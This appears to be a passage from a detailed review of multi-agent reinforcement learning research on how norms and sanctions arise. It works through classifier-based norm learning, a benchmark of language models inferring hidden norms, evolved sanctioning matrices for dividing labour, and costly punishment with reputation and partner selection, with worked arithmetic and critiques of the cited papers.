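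Vinitsky and colleagues compared these agents with ordinary policy-gradient learners that had the same beam but no pseudo-reward. They ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times and Clean Up 10 times. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents with the Classifier Norm Model raised the average share of the dominant colour above 50 per cent and earned a higher collective return. In Clean Up, they settled on one type of pollution to clean and again earned a higher collective return. These returns include the penalties agents suffered but exclude the pseudo-rewards, so the benefits of coordination outweighed the losses from enforcing it.

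The agents landed about as many hits in total as ordinary learners in Allelopathic Harvest, and more in Clean Up. The improvement must therefore have come from a change in whom they punished and when.

To check this, Vinitsky and colleagues estimated how likely agents were to fire at targets of each colour. The pseudo-reward widened the difference in this likelihood between grey agents and agents of the dominant colour, and between agents of the second most common colour and those of the dominant one. An agent could therefore expect less punishment if it planted and if it planted what most others did. This is direct evidence, missing from the COOPER experiments, that the group treated deviation worse than conformity.

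None of Vinitsky and colleagues' comparisons removes the beam, so they do not show whether agents with a beam and a classifier do better than agents without a beam. In the original Allelopathic Harvest, which had 24 agents and five berry colours, Köster, McKee and colleagues found that ordinary learners coordinated better on one colour with the beam disabled. Indiscriminate attacks may also have caused some of the ordinary learners' difficulties in the later study. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from establishing a norm and how much from reducing the harm from undirected punishment.

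Ordinary learners can also partly coordinate without any norm. In one long run of the original world, 11 of the 24 agents preferred red, and the field gradually turned mostly red as agents with other tastes began to plant red too. Coordination remained incomplete even when all 24 agents preferred the same colour, because they stopped finding it worthwhile to plant once that colour reached about 58 per cent of the field. Agents that punish free-riders could in principle keep planting past this point, because an agent that stopped would risk punishment as well as a slower harvest.

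### The bandwagon effect

Vinitsky and colleagues say their agents show a bandwagon effect, in which weak patterns in early, mostly random behaviour grow into norms. If agents happen to punish one colour slightly more than others, their classifiers learn to predict this. The pseudo-reward then leads the agents to punish that colour more, which makes the pattern clearer in the public record and the predictions more confident. Agents of that colour lose reward and learn to switch colours.

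Equal weighting probably makes this effect much stronger. In the example above, agents fired at grey targets in 6 per cent of opportunities, but the classifier's output was above one half. Every further hit on a grey agent would therefore earn the pseudo-reward. Under the plain formula, the output would have stayed near 0.06, and the agents would have lost reward for nearly every punishment.

The first pattern need not be related to cooperation. Classifiers quickly became accurate even in a control experiment where they did not influence the agents. Because the classifiers saw only one image, Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the early pattern was simple, such as firing at an agent that might take a nearby berry. This may help explain how norms against free-riding arise. Agents that are eating tend to be grey and to be rivals for food, so selfish attacks would hit free-riders more often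 than planters. The pseudo-reward could then turn this side effect of competition into a rule.

For the same reason, a group may not settle on a good norm. If many agents happen to plant blue berries early on and the group punishes free-riders, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved. Several groups ended up with mostly blue fields, although every agent would have preferred either red or green. By the calculation in the table, a blue field gives the average agent 1, which is less than the 1.5 from a red or green field but more than twice what an equal mixture gives.

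A group would find it hard to switch from a blue field even without punishment. If agents convert a tenth of it to red, the blue harvest falls from 1 to 0.81, and the red harvest adds only 0.02 to the reward of an agent that prefers red. Such an agent comes out ahead only once more than two-thirds of the field is red, and agents that prefer green never do. Köster, McKee and colleagues prove a similar result for their version of the world: no agent gains by departing alone from a single-colour field unless it very strongly prefers another colour. The norm therefore matters most while the group is choosing a colour. Later, the way berries grow is much of what keeps the group to its choice. Most of the change in planting came in the first 100 million steps of training. After that, a few groups shifted slightly and one went back to free-riding altogether.

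### Freezing the classifier

Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training each classifier after a fixed number of steps, while the agents kept learning how to act. The cutoff was 50 million steps in Clean Up. For Allelopathic Harvest, the main text also gives 50 million, but the appendix gives 100 million. The classifiers' predictions remained fairly accurate after the cutoff, so the agents continued to punish in much the same way.

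Freezing the classifiers proved essential, because in ten runs of Clean Up where they never stopped learning, collective return rose sharply and then quickly declined. Vinitsky and colleagues do not know why, but they offer two possible explanations. Agents may give up free-riding faster than others give up punishing, so that stray hits fall mainly on cooperative agents and the classifiers learn to recommend punishing cooperation. Alternatively, once free-riding has almost disappeared, the classifiers may get no new examples of it and forget that the group punished it, which allows it to return.

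Equal weighting could make the first problem worse. Suppose every agent is red and the remaining hits are random. The punished and unpunished cases then look the same, so the classifier's output settles at 0.5, the threshold at which punishing earns the pseudo-reward. The classifier would then be close to labeling everyone as punishable.

Agents with a frozen classifier learn a norm only once. The designers decide when to freeze it by finding when its accuracy passes 90 per cent in a trial run. After that, the agents cannot learn to punish a new kind of free-riding or accept a better way of cooperating, even if their world changes. The model therefore has no equivalent of the way human norms can persist for generations and still change.

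In one of two further Clean Up tests, each with ten runs, agents trained their classifiers only on sanctions they had observed themselves. They did better than ordinary learners but not as well as agents with the public record, perhaps because each classifier had far fewer examples to learn from. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on making every sanction public.

In the other test, Vinitsky and colleagues set both α and β to 0.9. This reduced the penalty for punishing someone the agent's classifier would have spared, so an agent that froze a cooperative rival to gain one extra apple came out 0.1 ahead. Collective return fell slightly but remained above that of ordinary learners. The result does not depend on making the penalty twice the reward, although the test does not show what would happen if either were close to zero.

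### Publishing sanctions instead of rewards

Learning from public sanctions is appealing largely because agents do not have to reveal their rewards or policy parameters. Many of the methods described in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) require agents to know one another's rewards, and some also require access to the parameters of other agents' policies. The envious agents of Hughes and colleagues, for example, need to see what everyone else has earned. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that companies may want to keep their agents' reward functions secret or change them without affecting other agents, and that a reward function may contain private data about users. People cannot publish their rewards, but they can sanction others by honking or leaving a one-star review, so a shared record of sanctions could include both humans and machines. A car could use such a record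 to learn how driving customs differ between cities.

The privacy advantage is smaller than it first appears. Each entry in the record contains the context of a sanctioning opportunity, which in these experiments is an image of what the potential punisher saw. Agents keep their rewards and policies private but share views of their surroundings, even from moments when they punished nobody. With real cars, this would mean sharing a great deal of camera footage.

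*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) objects that real-world sanctions may not be public, which would leave each agent with too few examples to train a classifier. It proposes that agents instead work out which institution their group treats as authoritative. In the paper's fruit-harvesting world, institutions announce which behaviour is acceptable, and an agent built on a language model watches which announcements its neighbours follow. This agent identified the right institution faster than an agent without this ability. The approach requires less evidence than learning a whole norm from sanctions, but somebody has to write the announcements, and the neighbours in these experiments followed fixed programs.

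More basically, the classifier can only learn to recognise offences that leave a visible sign. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a classifier using short videos could support other norms. In their worlds, the designers supplied the sign by colouring the agents, then refined the colouring until it closely tracked cooperation. The agents still had to learn which colours to punish, but the designers had already made planting, cleaning and free-riding the most visible differences between agents.

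Vinitsky and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not fully understand how their agents select and stabilise a norm, and that in some games the agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair ones. This behaviour could be an advantage for a social scientist modelling human groups, since people uphold many such norms. It is harder to accept in a system meant to control real cars, because the pseudo-reward depends only on what the group tends to punish, and a group that mostly punished a minority for being different would earn it just as easily. Enforcing even a useful norm takes effort that agents could have put into something else.

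### Joining a group that already has a norm

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* distinguishes two functions of sanctions: providing evidence that a norm exists and giving agents a motive to comply. Agents in the Classifier Norm Model use the public record only to learn what to punish. They learn to comply mainly by being punished themselves, over many millions of steps. An agent joining an established group would need to learn much faster, ideally from other agents' mistakes.

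*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this. In each test, a model controls a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place, where the other agents follow scripts. A red X appears for one step on any agent that breaks a hidden norm. The 50 norms are arbitrary so that a model cannot recall them from its training data. For example, some forbid entering a marked area, and others require a zigzag queue. After 200 steps, the researchers freeze the newcomer's stated belief about the norm and give it new tasks in which the shortest route always breaks the norm.

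Claude Opus 5 did best of the models, completing 55.3 per cent of these tasks without a violation, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 44.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 24.0 per cent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7 per cent, so its main difficulty was working out the norm rather than following it. People reached 88 per cent, counting only the best performance on each norm.

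The models made poor use of public sanctions. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, believed that agents were not allowed to move close to members of other groups. It watched other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but revised its belief only after it was penalized for one of its own moves. Under the Classifier Norm Model, those 173 moves are approval events, which a classifier would have used as training examples. Human participants, by contrast, mostly reported relying on watching others, or on both watching others and making their own mistakes.

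Li and colleagues also trained a small language model to choose permissible actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke a norm. On norms it had not seen in training, its success rate rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

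## Evolved sanctioning matrices that redistribute reward

Agents in the Classifier Norm Model decide for themselves when to punish, and they learn from the public record what their group punishes. In *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), agents must instead apply their group's sanctioning matrix, a table that fixes how much an agent in one role gives to or takes from an agent in another. The agents learn only which role to take up. A separate search over many lifetimes produces the matrix.

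The problem is how to divide labour. In one of the two games, a settlement needs cleaners and soldiers as well as hunters, but cleaning and guarding bring in no food. Each agent would rather hunt and leave those jobs to others.

### Learning a role

A hundred agents occupy a 10 by 10 grid whose edges wrap around, so each has eight neighbours. At every step, each agent picks a role. Yaman and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among a few options with unknown payoffs and has no situation to observe. Like a Q-learner, the agent keeps one estimate per role and corrects it after each use:

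new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

With a learning rate α of 0.1, an agent that estimates a role's reward at 3 and then receives 5 raises its estimate to 3.2. The agent can't respond to what its neighbours are doing or to the state of the settlement, so it learns only a ranking of three or four roles.

At each step, each agent first receives a payoff that depends on its own role and its neighbours' roles. It then applies the matrix to its eight neighbours in random order. If the entry for its role and the neighbour's role is positive, the agent gives the neighbour that amount, and if the entry is negative, it takes that amount from the neighbour. The agent learns from the reward it has after these transfers.

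These transfers are zero-sum, meaning one agent gains whatever another loses. The fine in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, by contrast, takes 1.5 from the defector and 0.5 from the punisher, reducing the group's total reward by 2. Zero-sum sanctions can't change that total in the round in which they happen. They can raise it only in later rounds, by changing which roles the agents learn.

An agent can give only what it has, and no sanction can push a reward below zero. The pseudocode in the preprint *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) seems to reverse the condition for giving. As printed, an agent gives only if the gift is at least as large as its current reward. A hunter with a reward of 6 could not give a cleaner 0.60, while a hunter with 0.50 could, and would end up at −0.10. The condition for taking reward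 has the same problem. The preprint's written description is presumably right, and the inequality signs in the pseudocode are misprints.

### One round by hand

One published matrix, which evolved in a settlement with waste but no attackers, has only two rules. Hunters take 1.45 from each neighbouring forager and give 0.60 to each neighbouring cleaner.

Suppose a cleaner and a forager are side by side and everyone around them hunts. Each hunter brings in 6, the average payoff in a settlement where everyone hunts and nothing goes wrong. The forager brings in less, say 3, and the cleaner brings in nothing. Seven hunters border the cleaner and seven border the forager, but four border both, so there are ten hunters in all.

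The seven hunters next to the cleaner give it a total of 4.20. The forager can give two hunters the full amount, which leaves it with 0.10, and the other five get nothing from it. The random order determines which two receive it.

| | Before sanctions | After sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 0 | 4.20 |
| Forager | 3.00 | 0.10 |
| Ten hunters together | 60.00 | 58.70 |
| Total | 63.00 | 63.00 |

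The forager would have kept 5.40 if it had hunted, because it would have given up reward only to the cleaner. Once the forager learns to hunt, the cleaner has eight neighbours that hunt and receives 4.80.

That is still less than a hunter keeps, but the cleaner can't switch and earn the same, because waste would build up around it and be subtracted from everyone's payoff there, up to a maximum of 6. Its first hunts would bring in nearly 6, but once the waste exceeded 1.2, it would earn less than it would have by cleaning. A hunter that already has a cleaner next to it would lose reward by starting to clean too, since only seven neighbours would give it reward, for a total of 4.20 against the 5.40 it gets now. The same transfer therefore makes cleaning attractive only where nobody nearby does it. This fits the role maps that Yaman and colleagues obtained, in which cleaners and soldiers spread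 out so that the areas they serve overlap little.

A cleaner serves at most nine cells, counting its own, so a 100-cell grid needs at least 12 cleaners. The average payoff in this settlement therefore can't exceed 5.28 under any sanctioning matrix.

### Searching for a matrix

The search starts with random entries between −6 and 6. It then repeats three steps:

1. It changes the current matrix slightly, by nudging some values, adding a rule or deleting one.
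2. It gives the group a whole lifetime of learning under the new matrix, several times over, and averages the results.
3. It keeps the new matrix if its fitness is higher than that of the old one.

Fitness is the group's average payoff less a penalty for complexity:

F = R − λ × (number of non-zero entries)

With λ = 0.2, a matrix with three rules and an average payoff of 5 has a fitness of 4.4. One with ten rules and a payoff of 5.5 has a fitness of 3.5, so the search favors the simpler matrix. (The printed formula for R sums rewards over time, but the payoffs in the results are clearly per step.) Yaman and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that children and immigrants learn simple norms more easily. They also cite the argument that the accumulating burdens of complexity helped bring down ancient empires.

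The agents take no part in this search. Each responds only to its own reward, and none knows the group's average payoff, which determines whether a rule survives. However, the search had no built-in information about which jobs mattered. It had to find that rewarding cleaners helped the group, whereas the designers of the berry world chose the useful taboo themselves.

### What a settlement pays its cleaners

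Yaman and colleagues tested the settlement game in five settings and ran the search 30 times in each. Waste lowers payoffs by up to the stated maximum. An attack reduces an agent's payoff to zero unless a soldier is nearby.

| Setting | Maximum waste | Chance of attack | Roles learned | Average number of rules (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Hunters | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | Hunters, cleaners | about 2.5 |
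| 3 | 0 | 1 | Hunters, soldiers | about 2.5 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.5 | Hunters, cleaners, soldiers | about 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | Hunters, cleaners, soldiers | about 3.5 |

Setting 1 is not really a social dilemma, because once everyone hunts, nobody gains by leaving. Hunting earns more than foraging if enough neighbours also hunt, but at least five agents in a neighbourhood have to try it at the same time. Without sanctions, the agents all settled on foraging. With the penalty, every search ended with a single rule, either that hunters take from foragers or that foragers give to hunters. At 1.45 per forager, a lone hunter surrounded by eight foragers collects 11.60, so agents start hunting before hunting itself earns more than foraging. Once no foragers are left, the rule no longer moves any reward. Amounts from 0.03 to 2.8 survived the search. It is unclear why the smallest worked, since eight transfers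 of 0.03 would give a lone hunter only 0.24.

In a zero-sum system, a forager giving 1.45 to a hunter is the same transfer as the hunter taking 1.45 from the forager, although Yaman and colleagues count them as two types of norm. In both cases the forager must have at least 1.45 to lose. The usual distinction between rewarding and punishing has little meaning here, and the matrices are easier to read as lists of transfers.

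Read this way, all ten penalised norms that the preprint lists for setting 2 consist of the same two payments, from foragers to hunters and from hunters to cleaners. The foragers' payment ranges from 0.93 to 2.74, but the payment to cleaners stays between 0.57 and 0.64. The amount foragers pay hardly matters once nobody forages. Cleaners have to be paid for as long as the settlement lasts, and too high a payment would attract too many of them. By the arithmetic above, a hunter already next to a cleaner gains by becoming a cleaner too if seven payments exceed 6 minus one payment, which happens whenever the payment is above 0.75.

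Soldiers receive less reward from hunters than cleaners do. Under the ten norms listed for setting 3, hunters give each neighbouring soldier between 0.19 and 0.34. This is probably because waste builds up gradually, so a cleaner that switches to hunting does well for a while. In setting 3, an attack comes at every step and an unprotected hunter immediately gets nothing, so a soldier is better off guarding even for a small reward. In setting 4, which needs both cleaners and soldiers, hunters under one norm take 2.28 from foragers and give 0.57 to cleaners and 0.42 to soldiers.

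Without the penalty, the matrices had about eight rules on average in setting 1 and more in the other settings. Most of the matrices differed, but they led to similar role maps and payoffs. Many of the extra rules cancel out. In one norm for setting 4, cleaners take 1.26 from each hunter and hunters take 1.04 from each cleaner, for a net payment of 0.22 from hunter to cleaner if both can pay. As one would expect, the penalty removed rules like these without significantly reducing payoff in the settlement.

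### A pasture that can die

In the second game, agents are considerate herders, greedy herders or workers. Herders eat grass from nearby cells, and greedy ones take more. Workers get nothing but speed up growth where they stand. Grass D in a cell grows at the rate

(c + w) × (1 − D/K) × D

where K is the most a cell can hold, c is the natural growth rate and w is the extra growth from a worker. At c = 0.5 without workers, a half-full cell regrows 12.5 per cent of its capacity per unit of time, but a cell at a tenth of capacity regrows only 4.5 per cent. An empty cell stays empty for the rest of the lifetime. Selfish learners all became greedy herders, because that role pays most at first, and quickly destroyed the pasture.

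Yaman and colleagues again ran 30 searches in each of five settings. The printed (w, c) pairs were (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5), (0.27, 0.27) and (0.5, 0.5). In the first setting, nothing grows and no norm can help, so the penalty removed every rule from the matrix.

The labels c and w are probably swapped in the next two settings. As labelled, grass in setting 2 should grow only where there are workers, yet the evolved norms have no rule for workers and lead to a sustainable pasture of mostly considerate herders. In setting 3, workers should be useless, yet the norms reward them. Yaman and colleagues explain these idle workers as placeholders that keep herders out of a cell, but a swap is a simpler explanation. Just before listing the pairs, they name the two parameters as "natural growth rate and worker rate", the opposite order to (w, c). If the labels were swapped, considerate herders can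 sustain the pasture by themselves in setting 2, and the group in setting 3 has to reward workers or starve.

All ten norms listed for setting 2 move reward from greedy to considerate herders, but they also contain a rule between considerate herders, such as that each gives the other 1.09. If both have enough reward to give, the transfers cancel out. The rule must still have been worth more than the penalty of 0.2, or the search would eventually have deleted it. It may matter because of the limit on giving. A herder that has run out of reward still receives from its neighbours but can't give any back, so the rule shuffles reward at random among considerate herders, and perhaps those that lose reward turn greedy. Yaman and colleagues report that a few scattered greedy herders help the group use its grass fully without exhausting it.

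### Where the penalty hurt

With the penalty, only 4 of 30 searches found a norm that kept the pasture alive in setting 3, and only 7 of 30 did in setting 4. The successful searches did about as well as searches without a penalty, so effective simple norms existed but were hard to find.

The way the search works suggests why. Most of the successful norms have three to six rules, with amounts often between 1 and 5. If a matrix has only some of these rules, the pasture collapses and the payoff is close to zero whatever the other entries are. Deleting any rule then raises fitness by 0.2, so the search tends to remove them all. From an empty matrix, it would have to add several rules that are useless by themselves, each with an amount that starts near zero and each lowering fitness by 0.2. In the settlement, by contrast, a rule that gets agents to hunt raises fitness even before there is a rule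 for cleaners.

Yaman and colleagues archived results for penalties of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 per rule. Larger penalties gave simpler norms in every setting where a norm could help, and average payoffs differed significantly only in these two pasture settings. The penalty makes it easier to see what a norm does, but it also makes a group more likely to end up without a norm in settings where it needs one to survive.

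### Selfish, altruistic and planned groups

Yaman and colleagues compared groups under evolved matrices with four other kinds of group. Selfish agents learned from their own payoffs, without sanctions. Altruists learned only from the average payoff of their neighbours. Half-altruists gave equal weight to their own payoff and their neighbours' average. In the planned groups, the agents did not learn. Instead, a genetic algorithm assigned a role to each cell, choosing among 4¹⁰⁰ possible maps in the settlement and 3¹⁰⁰ in the pasture.

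The planned groups did best, as expected, because they avoid the losses from trial and error. Groups with evolved matrices came closest to them, followed by both kinds of altruist, and selfish agents did worst.

The ranking against altruists calls for some caution, because each matrix came from a long search in the same setting in which it was tested, while the altruists had one of two fixed weights and no search. It is also not obvious that altruism gives agents the wrong incentives. A half-altruist surrounded by eight hunters gets 3 for cleaning (half of their average of 6) and nothing for hunting in a settlement full of waste, so it should clean where cleaning is needed. It may do worse partly because nothing pushes it from foraging to hunting, while the matrix provides that push by taking reward from foragers.

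The matrices also suit the learning rate of the agents they evolved with. Norms that evolved at a learning rate of 0.1 still worked at 0.01, though more slowly. They usually worked less well at 0.5, where agents tended to get stuck in poor arrangements. When Yaman and colleagues ran the search again with fast learners, it found norms that worked for them. The redistribution needed to get the right number of cleaners evidently depends on how quickly agents react to it as well as on the value of cleaning.

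### Sanctions that nobody can refuse

The main objection to the model, made by Nayana Dasgupta and Mirco Musolesi in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, is that it assumes a metanorm that forces agents to sanction as the matrix prescribes, but doesn't represent how that metanorm works. Its agents can't punish unjustly or shirk their duty to sanction, so the model can't be used to study either behavior.

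In the hand-worked round, a hunter that stopped paying its cleaner would keep 6 instead of 5.40. The cleaner would lose only one of its eight payments and would probably keep cleaning, so the hunter would lose nothing. This is the usual second-order free-rider problem, because every hunter has the same incentive to stop paying. If all eight did, the cleaner would earn nothing and leave, and waste would eventually wipe out the hunters' payoffs.

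The fine on foragers would have the opposite problem, too much punishment. The punisher keeps the proceeds, so a hunter free to choose whom to fine would gain by taking 1.45 from other hunters and from cleaners as well. Turning the cleaner's 0.60 wage into a fine on hunters wouldn't help. Hunters could no longer withhold payment, but cleaners could take more than 0.60.

A group can still adopt an unjust rule, since nothing prevents a matrix entry from taking reward away from a useful role. But the matrix can't single out an individual, because it depends only on roles. Yaman and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it makes the norms impartial, as some human norms are.

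Yaman and colleagues call the system decentralised because neighbours carry out every sanction and there is no police force, whereas Dasgupta and Musolesi call the matrix centralised. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second is more relevant to the free-rider problem because the agents have no say in whether they give up reward or how much. This makes the matrix more like a tax schedule with perfect collection than like disapproval among neighbours. Research on voluntary gifts has found that agents behave quite differently when they can choose whether to give away reward.

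Yaman and colleagues acknowledge the assumption, and one of their two arguments for it is that metanorms exist. They cite laboratory experiments and ethnographic studies as evidence that people expect one another to take part in sanctioning, and note that other models of norms as public goods make the same assumption. This makes the assumption reasonable for human groups, but it doesn't explain how reward-seeking learners would acquire a metanorm. Fining agents that ignore the metanorm would only create another free-rider problem, over who imposes those fines. One remedy that Dasgupta and Musolesi mention is for everyone to pay into a fund for fines before play begins, which exposes anyone who hasn't paid even when there are no defectors to punish. They consider this a first step towards a central authority.

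The other argument is cultural group selection, the theory that norms spread because groups with better norms outperform other groups. Yaman and colleagues say it is critical to their model that norms evolve at the group level and that individuals can't decide alone whether to sanction. Otherwise, norms could not lead anyone to choose a role that earns less reward. They cite a 2019 study by Wang and colleagues in which agents' altruistic reward functions needed selection between groups to evolve.

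Group selection has to be stronger than selection within groups for this to work, which requires, among other things, that groups stay sufficiently separate. Yaman and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on these conditions, but their simulation contains only one group, with no rivals, no migrants and no members who prosper by ignoring the norm, so no selection occurs within it. The search compares each new matrix only with the previous one and accepts or rejects it for everyone at once. The results show that a good matrix can organise selfish learners if they all obey it, and that trial and error can often find one. They don't show whether competition between groups could keep such a matrix in place against hunters who would each be 0.60 better off without it.

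## Punishment that costs the punisher

The hunters in Yaman and colleagues' settlement have to pay and fine as the matrix prescribes. Agents that are free to refuse need a reason to punish. Reputation could give them one, since an agent that gives up reward to punish a defector might earn it back if others then prefer to deal with it. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested this in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (journal version 2025), using learners that could decline to punish and could also punish cooperators. When punishing a defector lowered the punisher's reward, no population learned to do it. A 2026 method called Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation does produce cooperation with costly fines, but a formula determines when its agents punish.

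### Choosing partners

Reputation is worth having only if others act on it, for example by choosing whom to deal with. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) gave deep Q-learners this choice without any fines or pseudo-rewards. In each round, every agent sees what each of the others did last and picks one to play with, and the chosen agent can't refuse. The two then play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Agents that are chosen more often play more games, so they have more chances to collect rewards.

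With random partners, the agents all learned to defect. When they could choose partners, they also defected at first, because they had not yet learned to choose well. From about episode 2,500, they chose partners that had just cooperated and defected against them. Cooperators then played the most games, and from about episode 5,000 agents learned to defect against partners that had just defected. By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90 per cent of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game. Most agents ended up playing tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move.

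Retaliating brings an immediate gain here, since defecting against a defector earns 1 instead of 0. But others see only that the retaliator defected, as under image scoring, and are less likely to choose it in the next round. Unconditional cooperators avoid this loss and still benefit from the deterrence, which creates a mild second-order free-rider problem. At one stage, they earned the most. The learners may have overcome this problem because the immediate gain was easy to learn, whereas the later loss of partners was hard to trace back to retaliation.

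The result also depended on how much the agents explored. With more exploration, they passed through the stages faster but cooperated less in the end. With too little, they failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

### A round with punishment

Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that when only the last move is visible, an agent could cooperate once to attract a partner and then exploit it. They replaced the last move with a score that builds up over an agent's whole life, and added punishment. Five deep Q-learners play 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each, in three stages:

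1. **Pairing.** At the start of an episode, each agent gets a partner for all ten rounds, either at random or by choosing one. A chosen agent can't refuse, so popular agents play more.
2. **Playing.** In each round, the partners play a Prisoner's Dilemma.
3. **Punishing.** After each game, agents decide whether to punish. In direct punishment, the two players may punish each other. In third-party punishment, the simulation picks two uninvolved agents at random, and each of them judges one of the players. Some populations use both.

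Every agent's reputation is public and always accurate. Punishing reduces the punisher's reward by 10, but the designers add back 7 (Scheme 1) or 12 (Scheme 2) if the target had defected.

| Action | Agent's own reward | Target's reward | Agent's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | game payoff | – | +1 |
| Defect | game payoff | – | −1 |
| Punish a defector, Scheme 1 | −3 | −3 | +2 |
| Punish a defector, Scheme 2 | +2 | −3 | +2 |
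| Punish a cooperator | −10 | −3 | −3 |

Dasgupta and Musolesi call punishing a defector "just" and punishing a cooperator "unjust". The scores don't cleanly separate cooperators from defectors, because an agent that defects and then punishes a defecting partner gains 1 point a round, the same as a cooperator that never punishes.

Each agent has a separate neural network for each decision. The choosing network receives everyone's reputation. The playing network receives the agent's own last move and its partner's, along with both of their reputations in populations with third-party punishment. The punishing network receives the moves the two players in the game just made. Agents therefore don't have to work out who defected, which they had to do in the berry world, but they still have to learn what they gain or lose by punishing a defector or a cooperator.

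### When punishing a defector costs 3

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested direct punishment, third-party punishment and both together, each with random and with chosen partners. Under Scheme 1, all six populations stopped punishing and ended up defecting. Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that partner selection and reputation are not enough to solve the second-order free-rider problem for such learners. In an earlier preprint with the same title, they reported without qualification that direct punishment was effective. In the journal version, they added the condition that agents who punish justly must receive a net reward.

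The set-up makes the benefit of punishing hard to learn. An agent that punishes loses 3 immediately and gains 2 points of reputation, which don't affect who plays with it until the next episode. That can be ten rounds away, and a discount factor of 0.9 reduces a reward that distant to about 35 per cent of its value. The punishing network also doesn't take reputations as input, so its input after a punishment is the same whether or not the agent's standing has risen. Q-learners with public labels faced a similar obstacle when they could not observe their own label. And in a population of defectors, an agent that is chosen more often mainly plays more games against defectors.

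The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that learners would use costly punishment if they could trace its later benefits, or if it cost them less than 3. Showing reputations to the punishing network may not help, because when Dasgupta and Musolesi tried this, apparently under Scheme 2, populations with either kind of punishment ended up defecting.

### When it earns 2

Dasgupta and Musolesi use Scheme 2, in which punishing a defector is profitable, for all their other results. They describe the extra reward as either an inner motive or something like the right to take an offender's property. All six populations now learned to cooperate, and the comparison below covers 20 runs of each.

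| Punishment | Partners | Cooperation at the end | Total reward at the end | Unjust punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | random | lowest, with small swings | second highest | disappears |
| Direct | chosen | slightly higher, about 90% | highest | disappears |
| Third-party | random | higher | intermediate | persists |
| Third-party | chosen | higher, reached slightly later | intermediate | persists |
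| Both | random | highest, reached soonest | lowest | persists |
| Both | chosen | highest, reached slightly later | lowest | persists |

Unjust punishment weakens deterrence because agents compare the risk of punishment after defecting with the risk after cooperating. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, defecting gains 1, so a fine of 3 deters it only if defecting raises the chance of punishment by more than about 33 percentage points. If agents punish 50 per cent of defectors and 30 per cent of cooperators, defecting adds only 0.6 to the expected fine, which is less than the gain of 1.

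Populations with direct punishment began in roughly this position. They punished more than any other population, and at first much of that punishment was aimed at cooperators. After about episode 140, agents began to learn that they gained by punishing defectors, and by episode 265 they had stopped punishing cooperators. Cooperation rose sharply around episode 350. As defectors became rarer, agents had fewer chances to gain from punishing, and by episode 475 they were punishing less than any other population, which gave the remaining defectors less reason to change.

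With third-party punishment, more of the early punishment fell on defectors, and cooperation rose sooner, but these populations never stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that this is because defectors disappeared before every agent had learned whom to punish. This fits Köster and colleagues' view that agents need to encounter offenders to learn to punish. Populations with both kinds of punishment directed it at defectors within the first 100 episodes and cooperated soonest, but they also kept punishing cooperators.

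These mistakes explain most of the ranking by reward. Punishing a cooperator lowers the group's total by 13, while punishing a defector lowers it by only 1, because the punisher gains 2 and the target loses 3. In the running example, two cooperating agents together earn 2 more per round than two defecting agents, so one unjust punishment cancels more than six rounds of that benefit. Populations with both kinds of punishment have twice as many chances to make this mistake. If punishing a cooperator took less from the punisher, the higher cooperation in these populations might outweigh the loss and change the ranking. Agents would then also have less reason to learn to avoid the mistake.

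The claim that unjust punishment disappears needs some qualification. In the published settings, a fifth of all decisions about whether to punish are random throughout training, and half of those would be decisions to punish. Agents would therefore still punish about a tenth of the cooperators they judge, unless the measurements leave out random choices, as seems likely.

Some of the difference in results between direct and third-party punishment could also come from what the agents see when they play, rather than from who punishes. Dasgupta and Musolesi gave each population the information with which it cooperated most. This information differed because seeing reputations raised cooperation under third-party punishment and lowered it under direct punishment.

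### What reputation added

Once punishing defectors was profitable, partner selection made only a small difference. Under direct punishment, it raised cooperation slightly and removed a cycle in which cooperation rose, punishment fell and free-riding returned. Under third-party punishment, it slowed learning a little. In every population where agents could choose partners, they learned to pick cooperators nearly all the time.

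Agents in populations with direct punishment ended up picking just punishers more often than agents in other populations did, but agents did not favour punishers in general. Where both direct and third-party punishment were available, agents picked just third-party punishers more often than just direct punishers. Dasgupta and Musolesi infer that third-party punishers are valued more. But agents choose partners only by their total scores, and both kinds of just punishment add 2 points, so agents cannot prefer one kind to the other.

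They also varied what counted towards reputation. Scores based only on punishing produced the most cooperation for the first 500 episodes, but much less later. Scores based on both playing and punishing did best in the end, although under third-party punishment, scores based on playing alone did almost as well. Without punishment or choice of partner, all agents defected, even with reputations and past moves available. Populations of 5 to 30 agents behaved similarly.

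### Letting the punisher keep the fine

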